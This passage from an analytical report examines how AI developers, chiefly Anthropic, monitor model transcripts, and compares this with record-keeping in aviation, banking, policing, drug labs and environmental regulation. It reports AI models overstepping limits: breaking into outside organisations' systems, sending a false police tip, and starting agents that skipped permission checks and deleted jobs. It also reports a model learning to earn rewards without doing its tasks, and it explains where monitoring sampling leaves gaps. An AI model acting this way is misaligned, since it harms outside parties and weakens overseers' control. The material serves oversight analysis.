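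Human readers also trusted the models' stated reasoning too much. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because the models' reasoning described the internet as part of the exercise. It later read the same transcripts more closely and reran the models from various points with altered evidence. It now believes the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it regrets relying on what Claude said it believed.

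"Reviewed" can mean anything from a search for web addresses to weeks of experiments on a single run. When an organisation reports having reviewed 481 million transcripts, readers also need to know how closely anyone examined them. METR will now examine the incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts from outside the periods in which the incidents occurred.

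In October Anthropic disclosed another late discovery. A Claude model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July, and the company told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Such a delay includes the time until someone finds the transcript and the time until the company then tells the people affected. Better monitoring shortens only the first. Anthropic gave the date of discovery in the July cases, so outsiders could see that almost the whole delay came before it. If a company publishes only the dates of the event and the notice, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay came before the discovery and how much came after.

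### How much of its own AI use Anthropic checks

Anthropic also checks how its own employees use its models. Its August 2026 risk report, which thezvi quotes, gives the share of traffic that programs examine afterwards. The shares below apply to most employees, and some of them overlap.

| Internal traffic | Share that a program examines |
|---|---|
| Models' reasoning and output in the most common agent software | All |
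| Other reasoning and output with signs of tool use | 5% |
| Steps in common coding agents where using a tool could have a significant effect, with the prompts | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use, with the prompts | 0.2% |
| All traffic, with the prompts | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

After the second filter has removed the likely false alarms, researchers read about 50 cases a week themselves.

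This design makes higher-stakes records more likely to be read. A step that could have a significant effect is over a hundred times as likely to be examined as ordinary tool use outside the common software, which does not fit the worry that organisations look harder at routine decisions than at consequential ones.

A low sampling rate is also more likely to catch long campaigns of misconduct than single brief actions, such as sending one form or deleting one folder. If the software picks steps independently at 0.2%, it has about an 86% chance of picking at least one step from a run with 1,000 suspicious ones. It has a 1-in-500 chance of picking a single action, so it would usually miss a quick mistake, even one that can't be undone.

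Some employees' AI use is neither logged nor monitored. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, describes one such case. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had updated, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs.

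Staff noticed the deletion because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. The incident is a small counterexample to the pattern in the table, since some of the company's most sensitive computers had an unmonitored user. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of those computers.

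The report also mentions non-coding uses that Anthropic mostly logs but excludes from this monitoring. Those logs would help an investigator who already had a reason to open them, but otherwise they go unread, like the bank's file of misread incomes.

Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated flags as false alarms when checking training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. As a result, some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By the spring, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and in April it froze changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for various problems, and returned them to use only after repairs.

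A reader who has seen hundreds of false flags may understandably get into the habit of dismissing them. In the worked example, more than 99.9% of the first program's flags were false, so a reader who dismissed every one without looking would have been right almost every time. A manager can check for this habit by adding a few known errors to the queue and counting how many the readers catch.

### Flags that nobody recorded

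In most of the failures so far, people did not read the records. Anthropic's August report also disclosed a failure in which the records staff should have used to decide what to read did not exist.

Anthropic pays outside contractors to hold conversations with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025, its newest models had classifiers, programs meant to detect and block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged conversations on the contractors' platforms, so nothing reached the people who review flags. This lasted until April 2026, by which time about 50,000 people had generated some 133 million exchanges.

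A single setting had thus disabled both the blocking and the records that would have shown it was off. If the recording had stayed on, reviewers would have seen flagged conversations continue to the end and might have asked why. Engineers can avoid this by controlling blocking and recording separately, so that nobody can switch off a check without leaving a record.

The platforms were missing from Anthropic's flags, and the company now acknowledges that its first risk report, in February 2026, also "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The bank employee who left the scoring model off the inventory made much the same mistake. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk that its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

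Someone might have spotted the gap by counting flags. Some contractors' job was to try to make the models misbehave, so their conversations should have set off the classifiers fairly regularly. Zero flags from the contractors, month after month, would have strongly suggested that the counter was broken. As with the bank's refusal letters, someone has to look at the total as well as the individual flags.

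The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic was able to have another model, Claude Sonnet 5, review every message people had sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with potential for both harmless and harmful use.

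People read 92 transcripts, and a program judged the rest of the 133 million exchanges. How reassuring that is depends on how well the program did the task. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also thinks the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The repair depended on how long the company had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the search could have covered only the last of the eleven months. Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of data from customers who use its most capable models, according to ai.rud.is, partly because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For customers who had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing, this means more monitoring and less privacy. Thirty days would also be too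 short to catch a fault like the one on the contractors' platforms, unless someone noticed it within that time.

### How the incidents came to light

Routine reading uncovered few of these incidents. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the July search, and the fourth case turned up because Anthropic was preparing files for an outsider. The deleted jobs drew attention to the unlogged agents. The Next Web reports that in April an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained an access key and used models beyond their assigned work. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

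Publicly reported incidents are not typical, because a problem that routine monitoring catches early may never become an incident. In February, for instance, Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks, and discarded three days of training. Outsiders cannot tell how many problems organisations catch early for each one that becomes an incident.

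Anthropic argues that its risks are low partly because monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour. Thezvi doubts this, because the company did not notice its own models breaking into real systems until an incident at another developer led it to search. Anthropic could answer that it monitored staff much more closely than outside tests. But its argument still requires someone to read the records from the places where misbehaviour occurs, and in July the company was wrong about where that was.

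### The developers nobody can check

Most of this evidence comes from one company, because it has published the most. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* identified only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about checking transcripts after the event. Others, including Google DeepMind, may monitor their models very well or hardly at all.

Even the two companies' figures were hard to use. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged transcripts of invented attacks, but not how many of those transcripts passed the later filters and reached a human reader. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but the strength of that result depends on whether the employees caught subtle cases or only obvious ones.

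Counting disclosed incidents makes the careful developer look worse. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in their transcripts. One searches every transcript and publishes all ten. The other reads a random 1% and would publish whatever it found, but has a 90% chance of finding none. If it finds none, an outsider sees ten incidents at the first developer and none at the second, and may buy from the second. The public audits under New York's hiring law raised a similar problem, since employers with bad results could stay silent.

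A company that searches its transcripts can get bad press that it would have avoided by not looking. Fortune (2026), for example, accurately reported the July disclosure as Anthropic's models having hacked into three other organisations. This gives companies a reason not to search, in addition to the reasons they already have not to keep records. OpenAI's disclosure, however, encouraged searching. It made a similar search hard for Anthropic to put off, and Anthropic has in turn urged other developers to review their own tests.

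Anthropic, the most open developer, does not show everything either. It asked one of its own models to review a draft of the August report. The Next Web reports that the model objected to the complete removal of an incident it considered among the most informative, and argued that the company could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair, but left the incident out. The trust that helps oversee the company can demand an outside review of these reports, but had not done so for this one.

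To compare developers by the incidents they disclose, readers also need to know how many transcripts existed, how many a program examined and how many a person read. The August report provides part of this with its figures for internal traffic. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* also recommends that companies report what share of invented attacks reaches human review. An outsider could use that share to estimate the real number of incidents from the number discovered. If a company planted 100 invented incidents and 30 of them reached a person, finding three real incidents would suggest that about ten had occurred, as long as the invented ones were no easier to spot.

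## What finance, aviation, policing and drug manufacture show

Hardly any AI company publishes such a figure, and the logging rules in the EU's AI Act do not yet apply, so there is little direct experience of how well different rules on AI records work. Other industries have recorded risky work for decades, and investigators have repeatedly found gaps in their records. The gaps differ depending on whether the recording is started by a machine, by staff who are required to do it, or by the person whose conduct it would show.

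| Record | What starts it | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sound in an airliner's cockpit | A machine | New sound replaces it |
| Bankers' business messages | A rule, as long as staff use approved systems | Staff use private apps |
| A bank's inventory of models | A rule, once someone recognises the software as a model | Someone decides that the rule does not cover the software |
| Police video | The officer | The officer leaves the camera off |
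| Drug test results | The laboratory analyst | The analyst runs the test unofficially or deletes the result |
| Reports of environmental violations | The company that broke the rules | The company does not look, or does not tell |

### Sound from the cockpit

An airliner carries one recorder for instrument readings and another for sound, including what the pilots say to each other and to air traffic control. Both run automatically, so pilots don't have to judge which conversations are worth keeping. Once the sound recorder's memory is full, new sound replaces the oldest. In the United States, it had to hold only two hours of sound.

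On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. The pilots landed safely, but the cockpit voice recorder kept running and had recorded over the sound from the accident by the time a maintenance team went to fetch it. That was "right at about the two-hour mark", Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

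The recording had worked as designed, but it was later lost because somebody had to stop the loop and everyone who could was dealing with an emergency.

A loop of this kind works best for the worst accidents, because a crash usually cuts the recorder's power and so preserves the last two hours. After a near miss, the aircraft flies on and the recorder keeps overwriting. If two planes almost collide on the runway at the start of a five-hour flight, the crew's words will be erased about three hours before landing. Homendy counted ten investigations since 2018 in which the recorder had overwritten the sound, and Claims Journal (2024) reports that four of them were runway incursions, where an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. The gaps were in cases where nobody died, which is almost the reverse of the worry about AI records, but investigators can use such cases to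 learn how to prevent deaths.

The remedy was a longer recording loop. The UN's aviation body had called since 2016 for 25-hour recorders on aircraft built from 2021, and Europe adopted that standard (Carrier Management, 2024). In the US, the change required an act of Congress in May 2024 and a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) rule for newly built aircraft in February 2026. Airlines have until May 2030 to refit existing planes. Cost can't explain the ten-year delay, at least for new aircraft, because the FAA estimated the extra cost at no more than about $5,209 per plane, as AVweb's *FAA Sets 25-hour Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard for New Aircraft* reports.

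The union for Atlas Air's pilots told the FAA that longer cockpit recordings would infringe pilots' privacy and make misuse or unauthorised release more likely. The FAA replied that existing protections limit the use of the recordings to safety investigations. According to Air Data News' *FAA mandates 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new aircraft*, the FAA acknowledged continuing concern about what happens to recordings once investigators return them to the airline.

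A cockpit voice recorder with a 25-hour loop can also overwrite the audio of an accident, perhaps within two or three days if the aircraft returns to service. The NTSB (2025) therefore asked, in its final report on the Alaska accident, for effective airline procedures to preserve recordings as well as for recorders with longer recording times.

A bank can easily copy the automatic start, and it can improve on how the recording stops. Its software could suspend deletion for an application as soon as the applicant complains, so no employee has to remember to do it. The signal that something has gone wrong is much harder to copy. Everyone aboard the Alaska flight knew within seconds, but a wrongly refused applicant may take nine months to suspect it, so her bank would need to keep records much longer before overwriting them.

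A similar restriction on the use of AI logs would stop a manager from using them to push a loan officer to work faster. But it would also keep the log from a refused applicant, and no public investigator examines individual loan refusals on her behalf.

### Business on private phones

US brokers and investment advisers must keep their business messages so that regulators can read them later. The firm's own email or chat system archives each message, but only if staff use that system. From 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, looked for firms whose staff had sent business messages through WhatsApp, iMessage or Signal on their own phones.

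In December 2021 JPMorgan paid $200 million in penalties for record-keeping failures. In September 2022 the SEC imposed penalties of $1.1 billion on firms including Bank of America, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, imposed another $710 million. Fortune (2022) put the total at $2.01 billion and called the penalties the largest US banks had ever faced for such failures. Eleven more firms agreed to pay the two regulators $549 million in August 2023, according to Legal Dive. A year later Bloomberg (2024) reported fines of about $393 million for another 26 firms. These penalties alone total almost $3 billion.

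The firms in the September 2022 round admitted the facts in the SEC's orders. They had failed to keep the "substantial majority" of their private-app messages (ThinkAdvisor, 2022). The Hill reports similar findings for the 2023 round, in which the practice dated back to at least 2019. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, notes that the SEC's February 2024 cases involved supervisors and senior managers as well as junior staff. IAPP's *Financial institutions to pay $1.8B fine for use of unauthorized messaging services* (2022) cites a newspaper report that some supervisors had told subordinates to use unapproved apps instead of company email.

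The penalties don't show whether bankers moved their most sensitive business to private phones, because the rules cover ordinary business messages as well as sensitive ones. A firm can break them with messages about meeting times alone. A supervisor who steers staff away from email may well want to leave no record, but clients also use WhatsApp, and a banker may simply have replied there. The SEC said that some firms had "likely deprived" it of messages in various investigations. That is a reasonable inference, but neither the SEC nor anyone else can say what most of the lost messages contained.

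Even recovered messages would be easy to misread. Suppose a trading desk sends 1,000 trivial messages and ten important ones, and its staff move 5% of the trivial ones and half of the important ones to private phones. The phones would hold 50 trivial messages and five important ones. The bank could truthfully tell a judge that more than 90% of the private messages were trivial, although its staff were ten times as likely to move an important message. An investigator would have to compare the phones with the official archive, where only about one message in 200 is important, to detect this.

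The cases show how a penalty can work without proof of motive or harm. A US judge can assume that a deleted log was unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of it. The SEC, by contrast, needed to show only that the rule required a record and the firm did not have it. In the record-keeping model described earlier, that is a penalty for the missing record itself, and it applies even if nobody challenges the decision the record concerned.

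Lawmakers could attach the same kind of penalty to missing AI logs, but it would be harder to enforce in one respect. A private message leaves copies on at least two phones, so an investigator who finds nothing on the banker's phone can ask to see the client's. If a bank's scoring model never logs its score, there may be no record of it anywhere. Use of an unapproved chatbot is closer to the WhatsApp cases, since the employee's account may still hold the conversation.

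### Rules for prompts written before there were prompts

Banks and brokers now also have to decide which staff exchanges with AI count as business records. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that neither the SEC nor FINRA, the brokers' own regulatory body, has set retention rules specific to AI. A panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and suppliers told PYMNTS's audience that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. Red Oak, a technology firm, assembled the panel, and firms that sell compliance tools have an interest in that answer, but it is also the natural reading of rules that don't mention how a message is produced.

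This reading is clearest for communications sent outside the firm. If an adviser uses a chatbot to write to a client recommending a fund, the firm must keep the letter as it would any other. It is less clear whether the firm must also keep the prompt, or an earlier draft that recommended a cheaper fund. An investigator would probably learn more from that draft than from the letter, because it might show that the adviser had considered the cheaper fund and rejected it. A firm that archives only what clients receive will lose the draft. Firms have little reason to wait for a special rule before keeping prompts and drafts, since these are already text and firms already run archives.

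The approach depends on the type of organisation, so it does not extend far beyond finance. For example, a furniture shop whose AI agent rejects a claim about a €4,000 kitchen has no equivalent duty to keep its business messages.

### More paperwork for riskier models

Banks also offer the best counter-example to the worry. Their supervisors have long asked them to keep an inventory of the models they use and to examine the important ones more closely. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises national banks, asked for comprehensive documentation and told banks to apply its guidance in proportion to their risks.

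On 17 April 2026 the OCC and two other agencies replaced that guidance, on which banks and their suppliers had relied heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, bases oversight on a model's materiality, which combines its exposure (how much of the bank's business relies on it) and its purpose. A bank need only identify an immaterial model and watch whether it becomes material, but a material one warrants "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight". The guidance describes model inventories as common industry practice, which suggests that most of the banks it addresses keep them.

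The new guidance goes in the opposite direction from the worry, but it is rather weak. It states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it. It is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI, agents, and rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. If the bank in the loan example were American, its inventory would include the scoring model but might omit the fallback rule that refused people with less than two years at one address.

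Materiality is also a poor measure of the harm a model could do to applicants. The guidance defines model risk by the financial harm it could cause, mainly to the bank. Suppose a bank uses one model for $20 billion of company loans and another for $40 million of emergency loans, which average $800 and go to 50,000 people a year. The first model is 500 times as important by portfolio size, but a fault in the second could leave thousands of families unable to pay the rent while barely affecting the bank's profits.

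Canada's federal financial supervisor, OSFI, goes further in *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated banks and insurers. The guideline includes AI in its definition of a model and lists effects on customers among the factors in a model's risk rating. That rating determines how much documentation the model needs, how senior its approver must be, and how often staff must review and monitor it.

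OSFI also deals sensibly with models that a bank considers harmless. For every model it identifies, the bank must keep at least six items of information:

- an ID
- the model's name, with a description of its features and use
- its risk rating
- its owner
- its developer
- whether it came from inside the bank or from a supplier

A model with more than negligible risk needs eleven more details recorded, including its version, data sources, approved uses, limitations and who approved it. If the bank exempts a model from the full process, it needs a procedure to approve and track the exemption. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a provider that decides its product is not on the high-risk list does not have to write anything down. OSFI also expects banks to periodically survey their departments for unreported models. Such a survey might have found the scoring model that an employee left off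 the inventory.

Any organisation could adopt the six-item entry for its AI systems with almost no effort. The entry would at least let an auditor see which systems somebody had judged harmless and who is responsible for them. But all seventeen items concern the system, so none of them would tell the refused applicant what score she got. The counter-example is therefore relevant to the worry if it is about undocumented systems, but not if it is about single decisions.

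Unlike many other users of AI, banks also have their own motive to document and test their models, because they lose their own money when they lend on the basis of a faulty one. An employer whose filter wrongly rejects a good applicant usually hires somebody else and never finds out about the mistake.

In November 2026 the OCC began to fill the gap for generative AI and agents with a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for all AI. The OCC (2026) advises examiners that a bank's controls "could increase" with the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse, and that a simple agent with authority to start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that banks may classify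 their uses of AI by consequence and reversibility, among other factors. Those two criteria are close to this report's definition of a consequential decision. However, the framework sets no requirements, and the agencies have not yet published the request for information on banks' use of AI that the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced in April.

### Cameras that officers switch on

A police officer with a body camera usually decides when it records, and the recording may show the officer's own misconduct. *Wearing Body Cameras Increases Assaults Against Officers and Does Not Reduce Police Use of Force* (2016), by Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, reports ten randomised trials of the cameras. Officers wore cameras on randomly chosen shifts. On those shifts, the protocol required them to record their encounters with the public, with few exceptions, and to warn people that they were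 recording.

On average across the ten trials, cameras made no difference to how often officers used force. Officers reported more assaults on themselves during shifts with cameras, although they may have been more willing to report an assault when they had it on video.

The average combined sites with very different results. A companion paper, *Increases in Police Use of Force in the Presence of Body-Worn Cameras Are Driven by Officer Discretion* (2016), grouped the trials by how well officers had followed the protocol. Where officers followed it, they used force 37% less on camera shifts than on shifts without cameras. Where they chose when to record on camera shifts, they used force 71% more. At sites that departed from the protocol on both kinds of shift, use of force did not differ between them.

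The title attributes these differences to officers' discretion, which is more than the comparison can support. The trials randomised which shifts had cameras, not which sites followed the protocol, so the forces that ignored it may have had weaker supervision or more violent districts. Violent encounters could also have caused some of the breaches, since an officer who walks into a fight has less time to start a camera and explain it. Dividing ten trials into several groups leaves only a few sites in each, so one unusual police force could change a group's result considerably. Officers also reported their own use of force, and may have done so more carefully when they wore a camera.

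A later trial gives reason to be cautious about the 37% fall too. *A Randomized Control Trial Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) followed 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, and found no detectable effect on recorded uses of force or on complaints.

These trials measured how officers behaved, not whether the encounters they left unrecorded were more serious than the ones they filmed, which is what matters for records. They are therefore weak evidence that officers avoid recording serious encounters, though it is plausible that an officer would switch the camera off before hitting someone.

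Discretion over what gets recorded is also a risk with AI. An employee who can choose between the company's logged assistant and a private chatbot controls the record much as a police officer who decides when to record does. Software like Axon's Draft One can draft a police report only from an encounter that the officer recorded. A company can remove some of this discretion by making its approved tools log every use automatically.

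The main hope for body cameras is that people will behave better when they are filmed. This applies less well to a scoring model, which will normally give an application the same 58 points whether or not the bank logs them. Any such effect would have to come from staff, such as a loan officer who opens more files because she knows the system records what she opens.

### Unofficial tests in drug laboratories

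A drug manufacturer must test each batch before selling it. An analyst injects a sample into an instrument that separates and measures its ingredients, then compares the amounts with the approved limits. If the sample fails, the company must investigate and may have to destroy the batch.

In the years around 2013, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found laboratories that got round this by running unofficial tests, labelled "trial" or "test", and looking at the results before running the test that went into the batch record. According to one warning letter, staff had tested a batch sample six times and then deleted the data. The inspectors found such runs by searching the computers attached to the instruments and comparing the tests that had been run with those the laboratory had reported.

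The FDA calls this "testing into compliance". Suppose a batch is slightly too weak, but measurement error gives it a 20% chance of passing any one test. If the analyst tests it six times and keeps only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 74% (1 − 0.8^6). The record of the passing test may be accurate, but it misleads because the other five results are missing.

These letters provide much better evidence than the banking penalties do that people remove records because of their contents. A failed result gives people a reason to delete it, and the inspectors could sometimes see both the failure and the deletion. The letters can't show how common the practice was, because the FDA writes them only to companies where it has found serious problems.

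US rules on electronic records, in force since 1997, require a computer-generated audit trail that records the time of every entry, change and deletion, and forbid changes that hide the earlier value. The FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how this applies to manufacturing. A company must keep all the data from a required test and can exclude a result only with a documented scientific reason. The agency also recommends that whoever can alter files and settings be independent of the people responsible for the results. This goes beyond the tamper protection described earlier because it keeps an analyst from altering an entry, which is simpler than detecting the change with a hash chain.

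The rules also require the quality department to review each batch's production and test records before the company can release the batch. The company must keep the batch records for at least a year after the drug's expiry date, so the retention period depends on how long the drug could still harm a patient. A lender could likewise keep its records for as long as a refused applicant can still bring a claim.

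AI makes it very easy to test into compliance, which means repeating a test and reporting only the result you want. An official who wants to refuse an asylum claim can ask a chatbot for its assessment five times and file only the answer that favours refusal. A software supplier can run a bias test on several samples and publish the best result. In both cases the log must include the unused runs, with the question and time of each, and the person who chose among the runs must not be able to delete the rest. People often rephrase a question for good reasons, so repeated runs are not suspicious in themselves, but a complete log lets a reader judge whether the repetition was legitimate.

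Review before release suits decisions that are few and slow, such as accusing a family of benefit fraud, but it would not work for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

Drug makers must also keep reserve samples of each batch, so an inspector who doubts a result can have the drug tested again. AI users can only partly imitate this safeguard. A bank could keep the old version of its scoring model and the applicant's data, so that anyone could rerun the application and check the recorded score. This works well for an ordinary scoring model, which gives the same answer every time, but not for a chatbot, whose answers can vary. A rerun would also show only what the model calculated, not whether its judgment was right, because there is no approved range for how promising a job applicant is, as there is for the active ingredient in a tablet.

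### Companies that report themselves

The last kind of record exists only if the wrongdoer chooses to create it. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered reduced penalties to companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. A company that meets all the conditions avoids the part of the penalty based on how serious the violation was, but may still have to hand over any money it saved by breaking the rules.

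*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined which facilities used the offer. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Many of these voluntary reports came from companies that had good reason to expect an inspection. Regulators do not choose facilities at random, so part of the link between enforcement and disclosure may exist because worse facilities face more enforcement and have more to disclose.

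*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), a later paper by the same two researchers, covers facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. It found that companies were more likely to keep promises to self-regulate where regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Companies with a poor record of compliance were less likely to keep them.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that companies reported themselves with those the EPA had found by its usual methods, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor. So in at least one large programme, voluntary disclosure gave a fuller picture of minor violations than of serious ones.

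Companies were not necessarily hiding the rest. EPA inspectors look for serious violations, so the cases they find will be worse than average. The EPA also withholds the penalty reduction when a violation has caused serious actual harm, so companies have the least to gain from reporting those cases. That exclusion is easy to defend, since few people would want a polluter to escape punishment for poisoning a river by reporting it. But the programme's design alone could have produced the pattern.

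The SEC made a similar offer in its messaging cases. Its head of enforcement, Gurbir Grewal, advised firms to "self-report, cooperate and remediate", and promised a better outcome than if they waited for the SEC to contact them. The SEC had by then imposed large penalties, which gave firms a strong reason to follow the advice.

For AI, the results suggest that regulators who want companies to disclose bad decisions should first inspect some of those companies. New York City carried out hardly any inspections under its hiring law, and most employers have publicly disclosed nothing. Under the AI Act, authorities setting a fine consider whether a company reported its own violation, but unlike the EPA's policy, the Act does not promise a specific reduction.

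An organisation that uses AI may also have less to report under an amnesty than a factory, because it knows less about its own mistakes. A factory manager can compare a meter reading with the permit's limit for each pollutant. An employer has no similar way to see that its CV filter has misread eight years of experience as eight months. It could report that error only if it had kept the applications and rankings and somebody had checked them for mistakes.
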